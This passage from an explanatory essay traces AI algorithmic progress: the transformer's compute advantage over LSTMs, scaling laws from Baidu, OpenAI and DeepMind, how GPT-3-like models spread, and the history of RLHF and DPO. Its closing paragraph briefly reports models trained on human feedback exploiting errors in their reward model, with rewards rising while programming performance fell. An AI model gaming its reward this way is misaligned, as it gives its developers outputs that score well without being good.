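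They then measured how much compute each design needed to reach the same loss. Loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the word that comes next, so lower is better. At a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 6.28 times as much compute as the transformer. At the harder target of 4.4, it needed 26 times as much. Most of the other improvements they tested saved about the same proportion of compute at every size.

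The gap widens because the two designs improve at different rates. Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to each, of the form:

loss − 1.9 = a × C^(−b)

C is compute, 1.9 is the loss that no amount of training would remove, and a and b come from the data. For the transformer, b is about 0.094, so each doubling of compute cuts the removable part of the loss by about 6 percent. The LSTM gains less from each doubling because its b is smaller, so it needs a growing multiple of the transformer's compute to match it. The transformer's advantage therefore grows each year as budgets rise, even if nobody improves the design.

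Extending both curves to 2023 budgets gives a factor of 725 for the transformer, out of about 6,930 for all improvements, or about 74 percent of the total on a log scale (log 725 / log 6,930). The lower estimates by the same researchers, 352 out of 3,360, give nearly the same share. The size of the saving is much less certain than the share. The largest runs used on the order of 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 figure assumes the curves stay straight for another five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so better methods for scaling LSTMs could narrow the gap.

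In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reached a much lower figure for the transformer. They used published results for about 230 language models, rather than matched experiments, to fit an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data and date. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 22,000-fold saving between 2014 and 2023. To isolate the transformer's contribution, they added a term that lowers the predicted loss of every transformer by the same percentage. The best fit was 4.6 percent, equivalent to a 7.2-fold saving in compute (95 percent interval 3.3 to 45.7), or about 20 percent of the total on a log scale (log 7.2 / log 22,000).

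Most of the disagreement comes from that added term. A fixed percentage leaves little room for an advantage that grows with scale. The estimated saving barely changes between 10²² FLOP (6.6-fold) and 10²⁵ FLOP (7.2-fold), whereas in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments it grew fourfold over a small range. If the transformer's advantage does grow with scale, that growth would appear in Ho and colleagues' equation as steady progress over time, because later models were also bigger. Ho and colleagues warned that their extrapolation ignored effects of this kind, and that their data couldn't reliably separate individual innovations.

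Other measurements suggest that 7.2 is too low. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation model with 61 times less compute, although some of that saving came from other improvements made in those three years. Jack Sanderson and colleagues put the gain over the LSTM at 20 to 50 times for training runs of about 10¹⁹ FLOP. The gain was probably already in the tens when the original paper appeared. A gain in the hundreds by 2023 is an extrapolation that nobody has checked, because nobody has trained an LSTM at that scale.

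Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, so it helped most the developers who could afford the largest runs. Publishing it may therefore have widened the gap between large and small developers. An idea that saves the same proportion of compute at every size helps a university as much as it helps Google.

### Would another team have found it?

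Epoch AI estimates that compute budgets for leading models grow about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, if the transformer gave a 725-fold saving, AI would have been about four and a half years behind by 2023 without it. With Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 7.2-fold saving, the delay would have been about 17 months. Both figures assume that nobody would ever have found the transformer, which is unrealistic.

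A rival would probably have found the transformer fairly soon. Attention had been public since 2014 and self-attention since 2016. Facebook's ConvS2S, published one month before the transformer paper, already had attention, position vectors and parallel training, so its developers could have reached something similar by replacing the convolutions with self-attention. DeepMind was working on the same problem. Bahdanau thinks attention itself was inevitable once GPUs were fast enough.

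On the other hand, the transformer came nearly three years after the 2014 paper, and it was not invented by the people who understood attention best. Bahdanau says he lacked the "foresight" to see attention as a network's basic operation, and that on reading the transformer paper, "I immediately declared to labmates that RNNs are dead". The rival groups were also not very independent of each other. Kaiser had co-developed one of the earlier convolutional models, and the transformer paper thanks ByteNet's lead author, Nal Kalchbrenner, for comments. Fewer people outside the Google team were close to the answer than a list of precursors implies.

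Some other group would probably have published a network built mainly on self-attention within one to two years, by mid-2019 at the latest. That network might have been clumsier, perhaps keeping some convolution or recurrence, and might have caught on more slowly. The delay could also have been longer, because an idea whose advantage grows with scale can look unimpressive in small experiments. By luck, the transformer's advantage already showed on a translation test that needed only eight GPUs. A design that needed a thousand times that compute to outperform others could have gone unnoticed in a 2016 paper.

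## Scaling laws, 2017 to 2022

By 2019 several firms could train transformers, but it was hard to say how much better a far larger one would be. A developer pays for a training run before seeing the result, and a run a hundred times bigger than the last might have gained almost nothing. Scaling laws made such runs easier to justify, because developers can fit them to many small training runs and then predict the loss of a bigger one. The simplest form is a power law:

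L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and N_c is a constant that depends on the text. The exponent α sets how fast the loss falls as the model grows. If α is 0.076, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95. The loss therefore falls by about 5 percent whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. Similar formulas hold for compute and for the amount of training text, which researchers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words).

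### From Baidu to OpenAI

Researchers at the Chinese firm Baidu were the first to show the pattern across many kinds of task. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years of GPU time to train models on increasing amounts of data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four fields, the error fell as a power of the amount of data once there was enough data to learn anything. The exponent was about 0.3 for speech and images, 0.13 for translation and 0.066 for next-word prediction. Changing the network's design lowered the error by a fixed proportion but did not change the exponent. Hestness and colleagues pointed out that a developer could use such curves to predict how much compute a given accuracy would need.

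For language, the answer was discouraging. With an exponent of 0.066, halving the loss takes roughly 39,000 times as much text.

In September 2019 a mostly academic team put data and model size into one formula. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, worked at MIT, Harvard, York and Tel Aviv universities and at a small company. Leaving aside a correction for very small models, their formula was:

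L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset are, and the other letters are constants to fit. The second term is the loss added when the model is too small, and the third is the loss added when there is too little text. They predicted the full-size error to within about 5 percent using models a sixteenth of the full size, trained on an eighth of the data. Their largest language model had 41 million parameters, so the work did not require a large budget.

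OpenAI published its version four months later. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They found exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. The network's proportions hardly mattered compared with its scale, and the straight line on the log-log plot showed no sign of bending at the largest scales.

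Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research for OpenAI's "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" and wrote it with eight colleagues. Four of the ten left the following winter to help found Anthropic. "Scaling Laws" calls the Baidu study perhaps the closest earlier work and notes that Rosenfeld's team published similar predictions after OpenAI had finished its own. If that timing is right, two groups independently reached a joint law for size and data within a few months, though both had read the Baidu paper. Dario Amodei, who guided the OpenAI project, had earlier worked at Baidu on Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system whose errors fell as a power of the amount of training data.

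### How to divide a compute budget

A transformer uses about two operations per parameter to process one token, and about four more to work out how to adjust its weights. Total training compute is therefore roughly:

C = 6ND

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a bigger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute (C) for a bigger model, with model size (N) growing as C^0.73 and the amount of text (D) as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times bigger on only 1.9 times as much text.

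Most large developers did something like this for two years.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
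| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The correction in the last row comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, a team of 22 at DeepMind. They trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and estimated the best split of compute between model size and training text in three ways: by following models of fixed size through training, by trying many sizes at a fixed compute budget, and by fitting the additive formula that Rosenfeld and colleagues had used. The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so as compute increases, parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6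 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent.

The additive formula makes it easy to see why there is a best split. Fixing C means that every extra parameter costs some text, so the loss is lowest where the gain from a slightly bigger model equals the harm from slightly less text:

α × (A / N^α) = β × (B / D^β)

α and β turn out to be nearly equal, so the two penalties should be about the same size at every budget, which means N and D have to grow together.

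### Where the 2020 advice went wrong

DeepMind attributed the discrepancy to OpenAI's use of one learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short runs look worse than they were. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* with over 900 training runs, starting from OpenAI's procedure and correcting one thing at a time.

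| Procedure, with each change added to the last | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's procedure, approximately | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the network's final layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up, when the learning rate rises from zero | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size, with no schedule | 0.50 |

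The schedule made little difference, and the last step reached DeepMind's answer without a schedule. The other problems were worst for small models. The final layer accounts for a large share of the compute in a tiny network and very little in a huge one. OpenAI's warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the smallest models should have trained in total, so they needed extra text to get past it. That inflated the best amount of text at small budgets, which made it seem to increase very little as budgets grew. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), a separate analysis of the same puzzle, also attributed the discrepancy to small models and the way OpenAI counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had already corrected for part of the problem, which lowered their figure from 0.88 to 0.73.

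DeepMind also made a mistake in fitting its formula. The fitting program stopped too early, and the resulting constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the team's other two methods. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. They got about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind had used for Chinchilla.

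The most expensive training runs of 2020 and 2021 followed a rule whose errors a university group later found using models of under a billion parameters. Nobody published the correction for over two years, even though the additive formula had been public since 2019. Several well-funded developers seem to have copied GPT-3's choice of 300 billion training tokens without checking whether it was a good one.

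### GPT-3 under the corrected rule

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, puts the model's training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, D = 20N, so C = 120N² and the same budget would have suited:

N = √(3.14 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters

D = 20 × 51 billion ≈ 1 trillion tokens

GPT-3 was therefore about 3.4 times too large and was trained on less than a third of the text it should have been. In the formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it has a penalty of 0.06 for limited size and 0.13 for limited text. For the 51-billion-parameter version, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.08, and their total is about 8 percent lower.

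By that formula, the better split would have matched GPT-3's loss with about 1.6 times less compute. Rethink Priorities estimated a saving of about three times. Both estimates are rough because DeepMind's constants come from its own training text. Either way, OpenAI could afford the mistake, and it still produced the best language model of its day because it was willing to spend far more than anyone else. The better split would also have produced a smaller model that cost less than a third as much to run per word, so the error mattered more once many people used such models.

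### Idea, conviction and money

The idea of a scaling law was public before GPT-3. Baidu, which had money and engineers, published it in December 2017 with advice about planning compute, but its own model on GPT-3's scale, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, did not appear until December 2021. Google had invented the transformer and owned more computing power than OpenAI, but it also trained nothing like GPT-3 before OpenAI did.

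OpenAI also acted on its own findings before it published them. It probably finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, three months before the scaling-law paper came out. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as the largest model in that study, so OpenAI was relying on the trends to continue far beyond the range the study covered. In the paper, OpenAI estimated that the trends would break down at around 10,000 petaflop-days of compute (a petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). It described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop-days, more than a third of that amount.

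Trends in training compute and one researcher's recollection suggest that GPT-3 came about 11 months earlier than people in the field would have expected, with a 90 percent interval of 5 to 17 months. DeepMind and Google apparently already had the means to train such models when GPT-3 came out. DeepMind's Gopher followed within seven months of GPT-3's publication, and Google's PaLM, released in April 2022, used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

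That doesn't quite prove that they lacked only nerve. The Baidu study used recurrent networks, and its language results made scaling look like a bad investment. Scaling laws also predict loss, and nobody knew how useful a model with a given loss would be. Kaplan and colleagues warned that steady improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". GPT-3's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt was such a change, and no published formula had predicted how useful it would be. OpenAI's demonstration therefore gave its rivals information as well as confidence. Some of them had also begun scaling up already. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in late 2019, recalled that DeepMind had started scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push".

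The largest labs, then, had the money to train a huge model but were short of confidence that it would be worth the price. OpenAI spent perhaps $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including failed and preliminary runs, with a 90 percent interval of $15 million to $130 million. That is a small sum for Google, but it was a real barrier for nearly everybody else, however convinced they were that the model would be worth it.

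### How models like GPT-3 spread

Ben Cottier, who wrote the Rethink Priorities case studies, interviewed or corresponded with about 30 experts and built a public database of comparable models in 2022. He defined a GPT-3-like model as a dense language model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) trained with at least 10²³ FLOP. He studied nine models in detail. Seven were GPT-3-like, including GPT-3 itself, and the other two, Huawei's PanGu-α and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, were clearly weaker.

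The 23-month lag between GPT-3 and Meta's replication, OPT-175B, depends on what counts as a replication. Cottier allowed a difference of up to 2 percent on the same benchmarks, and OPT-175B was about 2 percent worse than GPT-3 on average, so it only just qualified. A stricter test would have made the lag longer.

Between the releases of GPT-3 and OPT-175B, developers built nine other models on the same scale without trying to copy GPT-3 exactly. They came from DeepMind, Google, Microsoft with Nvidia, AI21 Labs in Israel, Naver in South Korea, and Baidu and Inspur in China. The developers were spread fairly widely across countries for a two-year period, but they represented few types of organisation. Cottier was 85 percent confident that no university, tiny company, independent group or state laboratory had built such a model alone.

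Compute was the main obstacle. In the average project it cost about 16 times as much as salaries and about 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. These ratios are very uncertain (the first has a 90 percent interval of 3 to 81), and salaries understate how hard it is to hire people who have done the work before. EleutherAI got its GPUs free from CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted someone to test its hardware, but its model was still only about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Sid Black, one of the main contributors, estimated a 40 to 50 percent chance that the group could have matched GPT-3 with more GPUs.

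Engineering skill came second, and money could partly replace it. Cottier estimated that only the top three to seven labs had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3 with about $2 million for compute. With about $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have done it, because they could afford failed runs and wasted GPU time. Meta had already replicated it for about $6 million in compute, including trial runs, with a core team of 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25.

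Shared code lowered the skill needed to train large models. In September 2019 Nvidia released Megatron-LM, software for splitting a model too big for one GPU across many. It began as the code for Nvidia's own enlarged version of GPT-2. OPT-175B, Jurassic-1, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM all relied on it. A large international collaboration trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. Black found Megatron-LM frustrating to work with but very fast. OpenAI had not released its own training software, and Cottier guessed that the lack of ready-made code still delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by two weeks. EleutherAI also copied many of GPT-3's settings from OpenAI's paper, which probably saved it a month.

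Cottier called this a "diffusion cascade," in which other people's code, datasets and papers gradually give imitators what they lack, even if a developer keeps its model private. Google and DeepMind had their own software, so the cascade mainly helped developers trailing them, who still had to pay for compute.

The ranking of obstacles is one researcher's judgement from a small sample that includes only announced models, and many of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of several. Still, the main conclusion fits the dates well. Developers with enough compute caught up within months of deciding to, while EleutherAI, which had decided early, did not catch up.

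### Since 2022

GPT-3's training compute is no longer much of a barrier. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists open models trained with more compute than GPT-3. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B used about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP despite having only 1.7 billion parameters, and Trinity Large, from the American start-up Arcee AI, used 1.3 × 10²⁴, about four times as much as GPT-3. In November 2022 Cottier was 90 percent sure that no model uncontroversially better than GPT-3 was free to download. Many such models now are, and a small team can start from one without paying for pretraining.

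GPT-4 used roughly 67 times as much training compute as GPT-3, by Epoch AI's estimate, so compute still limits who can build a leading model, and building one now costs much more. Cottier forecast with 70 percent confidence that the top developers would publish less. This came true within months, when OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4.

Developers now deliberately exceed the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 21,000 per parameter. The rule minimises the compute needed to train a model to a given loss, but it does not account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A firm that expects to answer billions of requests can save money by overtraining a small model, even though a larger one would reach the same loss with less training compute.

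The formulas themselves are still changing. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, report that the additive formula is accurate when size and data are in balance but goes wrong when a model has far too much or too little text. The cause is that it treats the two penalties as independent, whereas in their measurements increasing size and text together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects add up to. The team, at Meta, fixed this with one more exponent:

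L = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

If k is 1, the new formula is the same as DeepMind's. Any other value makes model size and the amount of training text interact, as they did in OpenAI's 2020 formula, so Kaplan and colleagues were right about the interaction. On Meta's training runs, the new formula reduced the average error in predicting the three largest runs from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent. On another group's data, the error stayed at about 2.4 percent for the largest runs, but fell by half or more for runs that extended only model size or only the amount of text. The new formula also takes about a tenth of the compute to fit, because it can be fitted to runs that use little compute.

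At the scale of today's leading models, the two formulas give best ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by a factor of about 100. Researchers can't settle this from theory because they still don't know why loss follows a power law, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) acknowledges. They have to train more models and measure the results, and only a few firms can afford to do that at the largest scale.

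## Learning from human feedback, 2008 to 2023

GPT-3 was good at continuing a text, but that isn't the same as doing what a user asks. When OpenAI researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it continued the prompt with three more story assignments. After further training with human feedback, the model wrote the story.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main method for training models on people's judgments. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. University researchers had worked out most of the idea by 2012, and OpenAI and DeepMind got it working with modern neural networks in 2017. Few other developers used it on language models until OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, in November 2022.

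### RLHF in three steps

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they pay people to write good answers and train the pretrained model to imitate those answers. Then, in the first step of RLHF, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a labeller picks the best. Labellers compare answers because people find it hard to give consistent numerical scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues reported this from early experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

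The next step is to train a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model altered to output a single number for each answer. Developers fit it to the labellers' choices with this formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

r_A and r_B are the rewards for answers A and B, and P is the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A. If the rewards are 2 and 1, P is 0.73. If they are equal, P is 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices more probable. The formula dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players, in which only the difference between two ratings matters.

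In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is reliable only for text similar to what the labellers saw, so a model free to chase high scores can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model:

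R = r − β log(π / π₀)

π is the probability that the model now gives the answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A with a reward of 2 and B with a reward of 1, and the original model chose A 10 percent of the time. The best compromise gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). If β is 1, that is 0.1 × e² = 0.74 for A and 0.9 × e = 2.45 for B, so the trained model chooses A 23 percent of the time. If β is 0.2, it chooses A 94 percent of the time.

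### University precursors

In *TAMER* (2008), Knox and Stone of the University of Texas at Austin had people train a program to play Tetris by signalling approval or disapproval of its moves. The program learned to predict the trainer's signal and chose the move with the highest prediction, so it already had a simple reward model. By its third game it cleared about 66 lines. Most programs that learned without a trainer played randomly for at least their first 100 games, although the best eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines.

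Researchers in France replaced these signals with rankings in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). A robot demonstrates a behaviour, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the program updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and tries something new. They wanted to control swarms of robots, for which nobody could write down what each robot should be rewarded for. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag followed up with *APRIL* (2012), which chose each new demonstration to learn more from every ranking. A couple of dozen rankings were enough for two small test problems, driving a weak car up a hill and treating cancer in a simulation.

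*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that it follows the same basic approach as the French group and takes its way of asking for comparisons largely from a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli. Its own contribution was to make the method work with deep neural networks. RLHF therefore originated in universities, and two companies demonstrated it. Most of the credit has gone to the demonstration, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the 2017 paper the primary reference.

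The university research on human feedback reached deep networks only three months later. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each trained a program to play an Atari bowling game, and after 15 minutes of feedback every program matched or beat its trainer. Human feedback would probably have reached video games at about the same time without OpenAI or DeepMind, but this is little evidence of when it would have reached language models.

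### From Atari games to InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a program playing a game or controlling a simulated robot. With 700 comparisons per task, the programs nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robotics tasks, although they never saw the true score. The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. For those games, they estimated costs of about $25 for computing and $36 for labour at the American minimum wage, so almost any laboratory could afford the method.

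Ziegler and colleagues, all at OpenAI, then applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model wrote continuations of a story that people preferred to the original model's 86 percent of the time. It did less well at summarising. After 60,000 comparisons, it mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because hurried labellers treated copying as a sign of accuracy. Florian Böhm and colleagues, a mostly academic group, also trained a summariser on a learned model of human ratings in 2019, so two groups applied the idea to language at about the same time.

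OpenAI's next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), fixed the summaries largely by managing the labellers better. The team trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers, which reached 77 percent. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. Some of the gain came from the models learning to write longer summaries.

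*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to almost anything OpenAI's customers asked for. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked model outputs, mostly for prompts that customers had submitted. The resulting models were called InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which has the same size and design, 85 percent of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full GPT-3. Labellers who had produced none of the training data gave similar rankings, so the models weren't just matching the tastes of the people who had trained them.

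RLHF took little compute for a company that already had a model like GPT-3. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model used 60 petaflop-days, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

Anthropic published its version a month later. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 52 billion parameters and updated them about once a week with new human comparisons. They also had labellers try to provoke harmful answers so that the models could learn to avoid them. In December 2022 Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, in which a model replaces people in judging which answers are less harmful, guided by written principles.

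### The same names on the papers

The table lists everyone who co-wrote at least two of six papers: the 2017 paper, Borja Ibarz and colleagues' 2018 follow-up on Atari games, OpenAI's papers from 2019, 2020 and March 2022, and Anthropic's April 2022 paper.

| Author | Papers | Employer at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020, April 2022 | OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | 2017, 2019, 2020, March 2022 | OpenAI |
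| Jan Leike | 2017, 2018, March 2022 | DeepMind, then OpenAI |
| Tom Brown | 2017, 2019, April 2022 | None listed in 2017, then OpenAI, then Anthropic |
| Jeffrey Wu | 2019, 2020, March 2022 | OpenAI |
| Shane Legg | 2017, 2018 | DeepMind |
| Geoffrey Irving | 2018, 2019 | OpenAI |
| Long Ouyang, Ryan Lowe | 2020, March 2022 | OpenAI |
| Alec Radford, Nisan Stiennon, Daniel Ziegler | 2019, 2020 | OpenAI |
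| Amanda Askell | March 2022, April 2022 | OpenAI, then Anthropic |

The six papers have 59 authors between them, 13 of whom appear in the table. Every paper after the first has at least three authors from earlier ones. Amodei and Brown had helped to produce OpenAI's results, so Anthropic wasn't an outside group replicating them. By the time the InstructGPT paper came out, Christiano had also left OpenAI, for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Amodei, Brown, Radford and Wu also wrote OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper, with six others, so the same small group was central to two of the four advances.

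The overlap is partly because the six papers were chosen from one line of work, and a team that writes a sequel usually reuses its own people. Author lists also don't separate the person who had an idea from the manager who approved it, and they leave out the labellers. A fairer test is whether anyone outside this network was using RLHF on language models before ChatGPT. DeepMind used it for GopherCite, a March 2022 model that answers questions with supporting quotes, but Irving, who had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI, co-wrote the paper.

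This suggests that until 2022 companies acquired the method mainly by hiring people who had already used it, even though the papers were public. It doesn't show that these people were irreplaceable.

### After ChatGPT

The first open chatbots to follow ChatGPT mostly skipped RLHF. Vicuna, released in March 2023, was a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations from a website where people shared their ChatGPT sessions, according to *IterAlign* (2024). This was a form of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Vicuna's developers got some of the benefit of OpenAI's human feedback without collecting comparisons or training a reward model.

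Actual replications took a little longer. ChatGLM, a Chinese and English chatbot from Tsinghua University in Beijing, used RLHF and was released for download in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. By June, *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) had used it as a baseline for a new training method.

Meta released Llama 2 in July. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) complained in *Llama 2* that companies selling chatbots kept this stage of training opaque and hard to reproduce, then described their own procedure in detail. It used more than a million human annotations, while OpenAI's 2020 dataset had 64,832 comparisons. In their tests, human raters judged the chat version about as good as some closed models. Meta thus matched the method 16 months after the InstructGPT paper and about eight months after ChatGPT, though most university groups couldn't have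 afforded a million annotations.

In May 2023 a group at Stanford University removed much of the remaining difficulty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the drift penalty links rewards to probabilities, so a developer can work backwards from one to the other:

r = β log(π / π₀) + c

The constant c is the same for every answer to a given prompt. It therefore cancels out of the comparison formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards. In the two-answer example with β = 1, training raised A from 10 to 23 percent and lowered B from 90 to 77 percent. The difference log(0.23/0.10) − log(0.77/0.90) is about 1, which is the original gap between the rewards. The comparison formula becomes:

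P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [log(π_A / π₀_A) − log(π_B / π₀_B)]))

Every term on the right-hand side comes from the language model itself, before or after training. Developers can therefore adjust the model directly until its probabilities fit the labellers' choices, much as in supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model, no reinforcement learning and no new answers from the model during training. In tests on summaries and single-turn dialogue, it matched or beat standard RLHF.

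The largest model in those tests had six billion parameters. DPO in its basic form also learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which can be a weakness. When Christiano and colleagues used only comparisons gathered at the beginning of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which could lead to very long, repetitive rallies. For most groups, saving effort probably mattered more than this weakness, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with making training simpler and more stable. Reinforcement learning later returned to prominence with reasoning training, in which a program can check the answers.

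Published data and an open model let the Stanford group test DPO without its own labellers or a large training run. The group used comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had released and, for the summaries, a model from EleutherAI.

### Missing ideas or missing interest

ChatGPT came out 65 months after the 2017 paper. The comparison formula dated from 1952, and researchers had been using rankings to train robots since 2011, so a lack of ideas explains little of that gap.

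Until about 2019, researchers lacked a language model good enough to be worth steering. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls building a prototype with an LSTM language model in mid-2017 and finding it too unpromising to scale up. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and the paper by Ziegler and colleagues followed seven months later.

After that, large and small developers faced different obstacles. OpenAI had published code in 2019 and its comparison data in 2020, so a small group could have tried the method. But Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered small models' scores on standard tests, while it raised the scores of models with 13 billion parameters or more when the prompt included no examples. The benefit grew with scale, as it had with the transformer, so a university testing RLHF on a small model could easily have concluded that it wasn't worth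 the trouble.

That excuse doesn't apply to Google, which had very large models and was already collecting human ratings to improve LaMDA, the chatbot it described in January 2022. It used those ratings for supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The InstructGPT paper also provided public evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models much more useful. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, written by an outside researcher soon after the paper appeared, predicted that the method would be "a big deal", even for people who cared only about capabilities. Most companies didn't act on that evidence until ChatGPT had attracted an enormous audience.

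People disagree about how much difference the original group made. In the comments under Christiano's post, one critic says that no capabilities-focused lab besides OpenAI and Anthropic had set up RLHF by the time of ChatGPT, and that Anthropic's staff were largely the same people. The critic overlooked GopherCite, but Irving's role in it fits the argument. Christiano replies that somebody would certainly have done RLHF, and that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The InstructGPT results suggest that his second claim understates the effect of RLHF. Labellers preferred InstructGPT 73 percent of the time to a model of the same size trained only on example answers. That is a large improvement, though a chatbot trained only on examples would probably still have been popular.

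Without OpenAI's group, RLHF would probably have reached large language models one to three years later. Böhm and colleagues had the method working on summaries in 2019, but they had no model like GPT-3 to apply it to, and the companies that did were not in a hurry. Once ChatGPT had shown how useful the method was, outsiders needed only four to eight months to build chatbots with it. The release of LLaMA's weights in early 2023 made this much easier for small groups, but Meta and Google had suitable models of their own by 2022. Their delay after 2020 was mostly due to a lack of interest.

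## Reasoning training, 2022 to 2025

Language models trained on human feedback can learn to exploit errors in the reward model that scores their answers. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek found that the longer it trained a model with a reward model for helpfulness, the higher the rewards went and the worse the model did at programming contests. Maths problems with known answers are much harder to exploit because a simple program can check the answers.

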